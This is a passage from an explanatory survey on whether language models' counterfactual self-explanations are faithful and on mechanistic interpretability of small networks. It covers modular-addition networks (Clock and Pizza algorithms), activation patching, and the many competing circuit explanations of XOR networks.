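They then gave the model a six-step procedure that involved imagining each revised house in a new conversation and predicting its own answer. Validity rose only from 21.4 to 23.3 per cent, and the valid revisions overshot slightly more. In one response, the model reduced a house from 10,000 square feet to 9,500 and wrote that this might be enough to bring the price below 1.5 million. Mayne and colleagues note that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would answer in a separate conversation.

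### Film reviews and larger models

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results for large models in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They tested four Llama 3 models and six Qwen 2.5 models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model classified film reviews as positive or negative and, in a second task, judged whether a statement follows from a short text. It then edited the text to try to reverse its own answer, and classified the edited version.

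Larger models succeeded far more often. On film reviews, the share of edits that changed the model's prediction rose from 4 per cent for the smallest Llama model to 89 per cent for the largest, and from 12 to 87 per cent for Qwen. Over both tasks, the share rose by 11.9 percentage points with each doubling in model size (95 per cent confidence interval 9.2 to 14.7).

Kalyvas and colleagues measured how close each edit stayed to the original text:

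$$\text{closeness} = 1 - \frac{\text{edit distance}}{\text{length of the longer text}}$$

Their example is a review that reads "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience." The edited version reads "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising." The edit replaces four of the original's 11 words and deletes three, so the closeness is 1 − 7/11 = 0.36.

Another version of the request asks the model to give a rationale, listing the words behind its verdict, and then to change only those words. The edited review ends "and managed to engage the audience". That takes three replacements, so the closeness is 1 − 3/11 = 0.73.

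Asking for a rationale usually made the edits look better. It gave the highest closeness in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and task, and in 15 it gave the largest share of changes to words that human annotators had marked as evidence for the correct answer. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on film reviews, it raised closeness from 0.74 with the plain request to 0.90, but lowered the share of edits that changed the model's prediction from 92 to 82 per cent. Someone judging those edits by appearance would therefore prefer the less faithful explanations.

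Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that asking for a rationale lowers faithfulness in general, but their results are more mixed. On average, 63 per cent of the rationale-first edits changed the prediction, compared with 62 per cent for the plain request and 65 per cent for a request made in the same conversation as the original classification. The rationale helped in 11 of the 20 combinations, mostly with smaller models, and hurt the three largest Qwen models on both tasks.

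### Why both studies can be right

A comparison of two closely related models suggests that the tasks account for much of the difference. Llama 3.1 70B's counterfactuals changed its own prediction for 82 to 96 per cent of film reviews, depending on the request. When Llama 3.3 70B was asked for minimal revisions in the income task, its counterfactuals changed its prediction for only 15 per cent of people.

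A model can reverse its verdict on a review by replacing "dull" with "engaging". This requires knowledge of what the words mean, but not of where the model's decision boundary lies, because the new review is clearly positive. General knowledge helps less with income predictions. It suggests that older and better-educated people usually earn more, which gives the direction of the change but not the age at which the model's prediction switches. The direction is enough to produce a valid revision if the model is allowed to overshoot, as it was in the unconstrained request.

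The studies also use different definitions of "minimal". Closeness compares the size of an edit with the length of the text, while excess distance compares it with the smallest edit that would have worked. If a model changes 30 words of a 300-word review, the closeness is 0.9, even if changing one word would have been enough. Kalyvas and colleagues say they do not claim to have found the smallest possible edits.

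The effect of size is also compatible with the earlier results. Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its performance, but their smallest model had 27 billion parameters, and much of the improvement on film reviews came below that size. With the plain request, the Llama model with 8 billion parameters changed its prediction for 80 per cent of the reviews, and the one with 70 billion parameters did so for 82 per cent.

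### Do explanations help people predict a model?

An explanation may be useful even if it doesn't identify the boundary exactly. *Counterfactual simulatability* is the extent to which an explanation helps someone predict how the model will answer changed inputs. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tests this with yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge.

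In the study, a language model was given a question and another model's answer, and predicted that other model's answer to an altered question. It then received the other model's explanation of its first answer and predicted again. Explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 raised the accuracy of a weaker predictor by about 30 percentage points and that of a stronger one by about 15.

The accuracy of 28 human volunteers, who saw only GPT-4's explanations, rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. This gain of 14 correct predictions out of 700 could easily be due to chance or a second look. The explanations raised the volunteers' average confidence much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

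People predicted the model's answers best when the explanation stated a rule that also applied to the altered question. At other times, a persuasive detail misled them. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly inferred that the model would call police work dangerous. The participant had guessed correctly before seeing the explanation.

### Tests of newer models

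All the models tested in these three studies, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, now have newer replacements. Researchers have tested some newer models, but not with the complete grid of inputs needed to find the nearest counterfactual.

Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked six models to make the smallest realistic change to a medical exam question that would make a specified wrong answer correct. Only 25.3 per cent of 900 attempts succeeded. MedGemma, a medical model, did best at 63.3 per cent. MiniMax M2.5 and GLM-4.7 Flash, which are newer than the models in the income task, succeeded in 25.3 and 10.7 per cent of their attempts respectively. In more than half of the failures, the model's answer stayed the same after the change.

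In one success, the model could calculate exactly what to change. The question defined a heparin dose as 60 × weight × 0.5 units, so doubling the patient's weight from 50 to 100 kilograms doubled the dose from 1,500 units to the target of 3,000. In one failure, GPT-4o mini changed a patient with bowel disease from a man to a woman, which had no effect on its answer. This test is stricter than one that only requires the prediction to change. Other language models judged whether the edits were realistic, and no doctor checked them.

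Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. These models explained their answers in ordinary prose instead of proposing counterfactuals, and five other language models used the explanations to predict answers to similar questions. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanations achieve:

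$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

For example, raising accuracy from 80 to 84 per cent gives a score of 0.04/0.20, or 20 per cent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 per cent, so every model's explanations helped. However, for 5 to 15 per cent of the predictions, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

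In one of these cases, a car could kill four men by going straight or four women by swerving. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, on the principle that it should not intervene when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men. The predictors in this study were all language models, and Hong and Roth's results suggest that people might benefit much less.

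### Running the proposed counterfactual

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used the measured effects of thousands of prompt edits to train models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The models became considerably better at this, even on kinds of prompts that the training had not covered. The poor results on the income task may therefore be partly due to a lack of such training.

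But Karvonen and colleagues also point out that anyone with access to the model can run the edited prompt. In one of their cases, doing so gave better evidence than any explanation from the model could have. Gemma 3 was shown a line of code that returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, and it described the range as 2 to 9. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 runs when the code's two inputs were called "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

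A model's own counterfactual is a suggestion that should be tested on the model before anyone relies on it. The test should take place in a new conversation, because the earlier answer might influence the new one, and it is worth repeating if the model's answers vary.

Running the model a few more times can also correct a revision that changes the input more than necessary. In the invented income example, the prediction for someone with a bachelor's degree stays the same at age 26 and changes at 45. Testing ages 35, 30, 28 and 29 in turn shows that it changes at 30, assuming it changes only once between 26 and 45. A smaller revision might still change the prediction at another level of education.

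## Two networks that add numbers: the same answers from different mechanisms

Running an edited prompt shows how a model responds to it, but not how the model computes its answer. Small networks that add whole numbers are useful for studying this difference because we can test every input and also examine the networks' internal parts. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two such networks.

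The networks learn *modular addition*, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. Hours on a clock face add this way with a modulus of 12. Six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12. Zhong and colleagues used a modulus of 59, which gives 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs. The network represents each number as a list of coordinates, called its *embedding*, which it learns during training. It then computes a score for each of the 59 possible answers and chooses the one with the highest score.

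Both networks are small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. One has an ordinary attention layer, which combines the inputs in a way that depends on their values. The other has fixed attention, so this layer can only mix the two embeddings in equal parts. Both networks learned to add perfectly.

### Two ways to add on a circle

Both networks arrange the numbers on circles. With a modulus of 5, neighbouring numbers are 72° apart, so 0 is at 0°, 1 at 72° and 2 at 144°. Trained networks use several circles with the numbers in different orders, but one circle is enough to follow the calculation. Let $w$ be the angle between neighbours, $a$ and $b$ the two inputs, and $c$ a possible answer.

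The *Clock* algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found in a similar network, adds the angles:

1. Place each number on the circle, with $a$ at $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$ and $b$ at $(\cos wb, \sin wb)$.
2. Multiply the coordinates to find the point at the sum of the two angles, using $\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$ and the matching formula for the sine.
3. Score each possible answer by how close its own point is to the result:

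$$\text{score}_{\text{Clock}}(c) = \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The *Pizza* algorithm needs no multiplication of the inputs:

1. Place the numbers on the circle as before.
2. Find the midpoint between the two points. It usually lies inside the circle, and all pairs with the same answer have their midpoints on one line through the centre.
3. Double the midpoint's angle and keep its distance from the centre. The network can do this approximately with absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$.
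4. Score each possible answer against the result:

$$\text{score}_{\text{Pizza}}(c) = |\cos(w(a-b)/2)| \cdot \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The name comes from the second step, since the lines cut the disc into slices and each slice belongs to one answer.

The extra factor in the Pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which depends on how far apart the two numbers are. For 4 + 4, the midpoint is on the circle and the factor is 1. For 0 + 3, the points are at 0° and 216°, so their midpoint is near the centre and the factor is 0.31. Both sums equal 3 modulo 5, and the table shows their scores.

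| Sum and algorithm | Score for 0 | for 1 | for 2 | for 3 | for 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4, Clock or Pizza | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| 0 + 3, Clock | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| 0 + 3, Pizza | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.10 |

The factor shrinks all five scores equally, so 3 still has the highest score. Pizza fails only if two numbers lie exactly opposite each other, such as 1 and 7 on a clock face, because their midpoint is the centre and every score is zero. This can't happen with an odd modulus, but nearly opposite numbers produce very small scores, so a little noise can change the answer. Trained networks reduce this problem by adding the scores from several circles, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer on another.

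### The same plots and counterfactuals

Here are all the answers modulo 5, which are the same for both algorithms:

| First number | Second number 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose we want the partial dependence of the answer 3 on the first number, where the prediction is 1 if the network answers 3 and 0 if it doesn't. We set the first number to 0 in all 25 rows and average. The network answers 3 only when the second number is 3, which is true of a fifth of the rows, so the average is 1/5. With the first number set to 1, it answers 3 only when the second number is 2, and the average is again 1/5. Every row of the table contains each answer exactly once, so

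$$PD(a) = P(b = c - a \text{ modulo } 5) = \tfrac{1}{5}$$

for every first number $a$ and every answer $c$.

The plot is perfectly flat, although the answer depends on the first number in every case. Each ICE curve has a single spike, at a different place for each second number, and the spikes average out as opposite slopes do. A two-feature plot would avoid this problem by fixing both numbers, which leaves nothing to average over. It would reproduce the table of answers exactly, but that table is the same for both networks.

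Counterfactual explanations don't distinguish the networks either. Changing one number always changes the answer, because no answer appears twice in any row or column of the addition table. To make 0 + 3 give 4 instead of 3 by changing only the first number, we have to change it to 1 with either network. For every input and target, both networks have the same valid counterfactuals, and therefore the same nearest ones by any measure of distance.

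We therefore know the answer for every input, but we still don't know which algorithm computes the answers. More plots or counterfactuals of the answers couldn't help us identify it, because we have already tested every input.

Real models have far too many inputs to test them all, and agreement on some inputs doesn't even determine the function. If two networks agree on 20 of the 25 sums, each of the other five could have any of five answers, so 5⁵ = 3,125 different functions fit the tests. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, points out that two networks can both fit every training example even if one has memorised the examples and the other has learned the rule.

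A single network can go from memorising to using the rule during training. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 60 per cent of the sums modulo 31. In one set of five runs, every network fitted the training sums within 100 passes through the data but needed 1,250 to 1,500 passes to reach 95 per cent accuracy on the remaining sums.

### What the scores and gradients reveal

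The networks' raw scores are more informative than their answers. In the ideal Clock, the right answer always scores 1. In the ideal Pizza, its score falls as the two numbers get further apart on the circle. Zhong and colleagues turned this into a measure called *distance irrelevance*:

$$q = \frac{\text{average spread of the correct answer's score among pairs with the same } a-b}{\text{spread of that score among all pairs}}$$

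A low value means that the difference between the numbers explains most of the variation in the score, as in Pizza. The value was 0.17 for the trained Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network.

Even partial dependence can distinguish the ideal algorithms if we plot probabilities instead of scores. To convert scores to probabilities, we usually take the exponential of each score and divide it by the sum of the exponentials. With the modulus-5 formulas above, the Clock's plot for the answer 0 is still flat at 0.20. The Pizza's plot is 0.23, 0.17, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.17 as the first number goes from 0 to 4. In a well-trained network, the probabilities are usually close to 0 or 1, so the difference would be much harder to see.

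Whether the two networks behave the same depends on what counts as their output. An auditor can tell them apart from their scores but not from their answers alone. Even the scores don't prove which mechanism a network uses, because someone could add a final step to the Pizza network that rescales its scores to match the Clock's.

Zhong and colleagues also looked inside the networks. In one test, they measured how a tiny change in each number's embedding affects the score. Pizza uses only the average of the two embeddings, so the same change to either one has the same effect. Clock multiplies the embeddings together, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. On a scale where 1 means that the effects always point in the same direction, the result was 0.99 for the Pizza network and 0.33 for the Clock network.

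In another test, they removed all but one circle from the embeddings. The Pizza formula then explained 99 per cent of the variation in the Pizza network's scores, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula. With one circle, the Pizza network got only 32.8 per cent of the sums right. It got none right when the two numbers differed by certain amounts, as expected if it struggles with pairs that are nearly opposite each other on the circle. With three circles, the Pizza network got 91.4 per cent of the sums right and the Clock network got them all right.

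Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention partway between fixed and ordinary. Networks with more ordinary attention tended to use Clock and those with less tended to use Pizza, with a fairly sharp transition between them. Some networks may use both, with different circles for each. Only about a third of the one-layer networks that added perfectly used circles. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left those algorithms for later study.

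### One algorithm or two?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later argued that Clock and Pizza are both versions of a single, more general algorithm, which resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. We can use that theorem to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each circle in the networks narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and only the right answer is in every circle's group.

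The correspondence is only approximate, because a prime modulus such as 59 cannot be split into smaller factors. As evidence, McCracken and colleagues replaced the activity of individual neurons with simple waves, and most of the networks they tried kept their accuracy. They accept that Clock and Pizza may differ in the details, and compare them to two programs that use the same search strategy but different data structures, and so have different machine code.

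Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that even the details are nearly the same. They took trained Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, and grouped the neurons after the attention layer by the circle they respond to. In both kinds of network, the inputs to a group of neurons formed a flat disc, like the midpoints in Pizza. They found the same similarity in hundreds of newly trained networks, and conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

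Results in their appendix make this conclusion look a little too strong. They recalculated the two measures from 2023 for their networks and found that neither always separates networks with fixed attention from those with ordinary attention. But the networks with ordinary attention were generally less symmetric in their response to small changes in the embeddings, and a few of their neurons responded directly to the sum of the angles, as in Clock. Most of the first layer may therefore work like Pizza, with a smaller Clock-like part that affects the scores.

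The question isn't settled. Sager and colleagues still treat Pizza as a separate algorithm, and every network whose distance irrelevance they report scored about 0.98, far into the Clock range. But their networks receive the two numbers side by side, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found high values in similar networks that matched neither the Clock nor the Pizza description, because the neurons kept the two angles separate. A high distance irrelevance is therefore good evidence against Pizza but weak evidence for Clock.

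Networks can also run the same algorithm with different numbers of neurons. Sager and colleagues changed only how strongly each neuron learned from errors. This raised the effective number of neurons in the first layer from about 154 to 254 out of 256, but the network still used the same calculation with angles. The network with 254 lost less accuracy when they deleted neurons at random. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that hand-built networks can use square waves instead of smooth ones and still reach perfect accuracy as they get wider. Whether two networks have the same mechanism therefore depends on if "mechanism" means the general strategy, the formula or the neurons that carry it out.

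### Copying an activation from one run to another

A counterfactual input can help to answer such questions if we also intervene inside the network. In *activation patching*, also called an *interchange intervention*, we do the following:

1. Run the original input and record the output.
2. Run a counterfactual input and record the activation of one internal part.
3. Run the original input again, but replace that part's activation with the recorded one.
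4. Let the rest of the network finish its calculation, and compare the new output with the original.

Researchers also often use the method in the other direction. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes a version in which they run the model on a corrupted prompt and restore selected activations from a clean one, to see which recover the original behaviour.

We can compare the ideal Clock and Pizza algorithms with a modulus of 5. The original input is 0 + 3 and the counterfactual input is 4 + 4. Both have the answer 3, so the answers alone can't distinguish the algorithms. After the attention layer, Clock has a point at the summed angle and Pizza has a point at the midpoint, each with two coordinates. We copy only the first coordinate from the run on 4 + 4 into the run on 0 + 3.

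| | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Point for 0 + 3 | (−0.81, −0.59) | (0.10, −0.29) |
| Point for 4 + 4 | (−0.81, −0.59) | (0.31, −0.95) |
| Point for 0 + 3 after copying | (−0.81, −0.59) | (0.31, −0.29) |
| Answer after copying | 3 | 4 |

The copy has no effect in Clock because the point depends only on the sum. In Pizza, it changes the midpoint's angle from −72° to about −44°. Doubling the new angle gives −87°, which is closest to the number at −72° on the circle, so the answer changes from 3 to 4. If we copy both coordinates instead, the answer stays 3 but its score rises from 0.31 to 1.

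The experiment distinguishes two algorithms that give the same answer to every input, even without seeing the scores. It could also help resolve the dispute about trained networks. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, a trained "Clock" network should respond to this kind of copying more like Pizza. To test this, we would first need to find the two directions in the network's activations that correspond to the coordinates.

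But the example also shows that patching can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. None of the 25 inputs produces the point (0.31, −0.29), yet the rest of the network has to process it. This is the internal equivalent of an input that gives a 22-year-old ten years of job tenure. *Position* (2026), a paper on the unstated assumptions of mechanistic research, points out that patching may activate a part of the network that normally plays no role. It adds that researchers assume they have found all the relevant pathways and that their measure of the output captures the property they care about.

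According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), patching can show that changing a part is enough to shift the output, but researchers often call that part *the* mechanism. That claim also requires evidence that the output depends on this part and that no other part could do the same job. For example, in a network that adds up scores from three circles, patching one circle may change the answer, yet removing it may leave most answers correct because the other two make up for it.

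The same caution applies to larger models. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues on the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They traced sums of numbers, months, weekdays and hours to a shared group of 28 neurons in one layer. Knowing that these neurons matter would not by itself show how they add, or that no other neurons contribute.

### Many explanations for one network

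So far, we have compared two networks that compute the same function. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether a single network has a single explanation. They chose XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, because the task is small enough to let them check a vast number of candidate explanations. XOR is addition modulo 2, so partial dependence on either input is again flat, this time at 1/2.

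We can build XOR from simpler logical steps in several ways, including:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

Both formulas always give the same result, but their intermediate steps differ. If a network uses the first formula, some part of it should represent "A or B", which doesn't appear in the second formula.

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each and looked for explanations in two ways. In the first, they started from the network and listed every *circuit*, meaning a subset of the neurons and connections, and ran each one with the rest of the network removed. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label the neurons in each circuit as logical steps that fit their activations, and found about 536 per circuit on average, more than 45,000 in total.

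Their other approach started from a formula and used interchange interventions to look for it in the network. Suppose some neurons are supposed to represent "A or B" in the first formula. For the inputs 0 and 0, this step is 0 and so is the final result. If we replace the step with its value for the inputs 1 and 0, which is 1, the formula becomes 1 and not (0 and 0), which equals 1. Copying the neurons' activations from the run on 1 and 0 into the run on 0 and 0 should therefore change the network's output to 1 as well. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps in which the formula and the network give the same result. Méloux and colleagues tested only two formulas, but found 159 ways to match them to the network's activations with perfect accuracy, including some for each formula.

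As the number of neurons per hidden layer grew from two to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four tasks. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

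The network's weights are fixed and anyone can follow every multiplication, so these counts reflect uncertainty only about which simpler description of the computation to accept. Some of the descriptions may be true together, since a network with spare neurons can contain several routes to the same answer. But others assign different logical roles to the same neurons, and the usual tests can't distinguish between them.

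One response is to prefer the explanation with the fewest parts. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because a completely different explanation may need only one more neuron, and in their experiments simplicity didn't single out one explanation. They suggest stricter tests that also account for the parts an explanation leaves out. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise treats agreement under interventions as necessary but not sufficient. It also criticizes the standard definition for allowing only a match or a mismatch, with no credit for a partly correct explanation.

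Another response is to accept several explanations and judge each by how well it serves its purpose. An engineer who wants to change a network's output can use any explanation that correctly predicts the effect of a change, and can test the prediction by making the change. Physicists similarly use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe motion in different terms but make the same predictions. This approach is less satisfying for someone who wants to know whether a network really computes "A or B" as an intermediate step, because two explanations that pass every available test may disagree about that.
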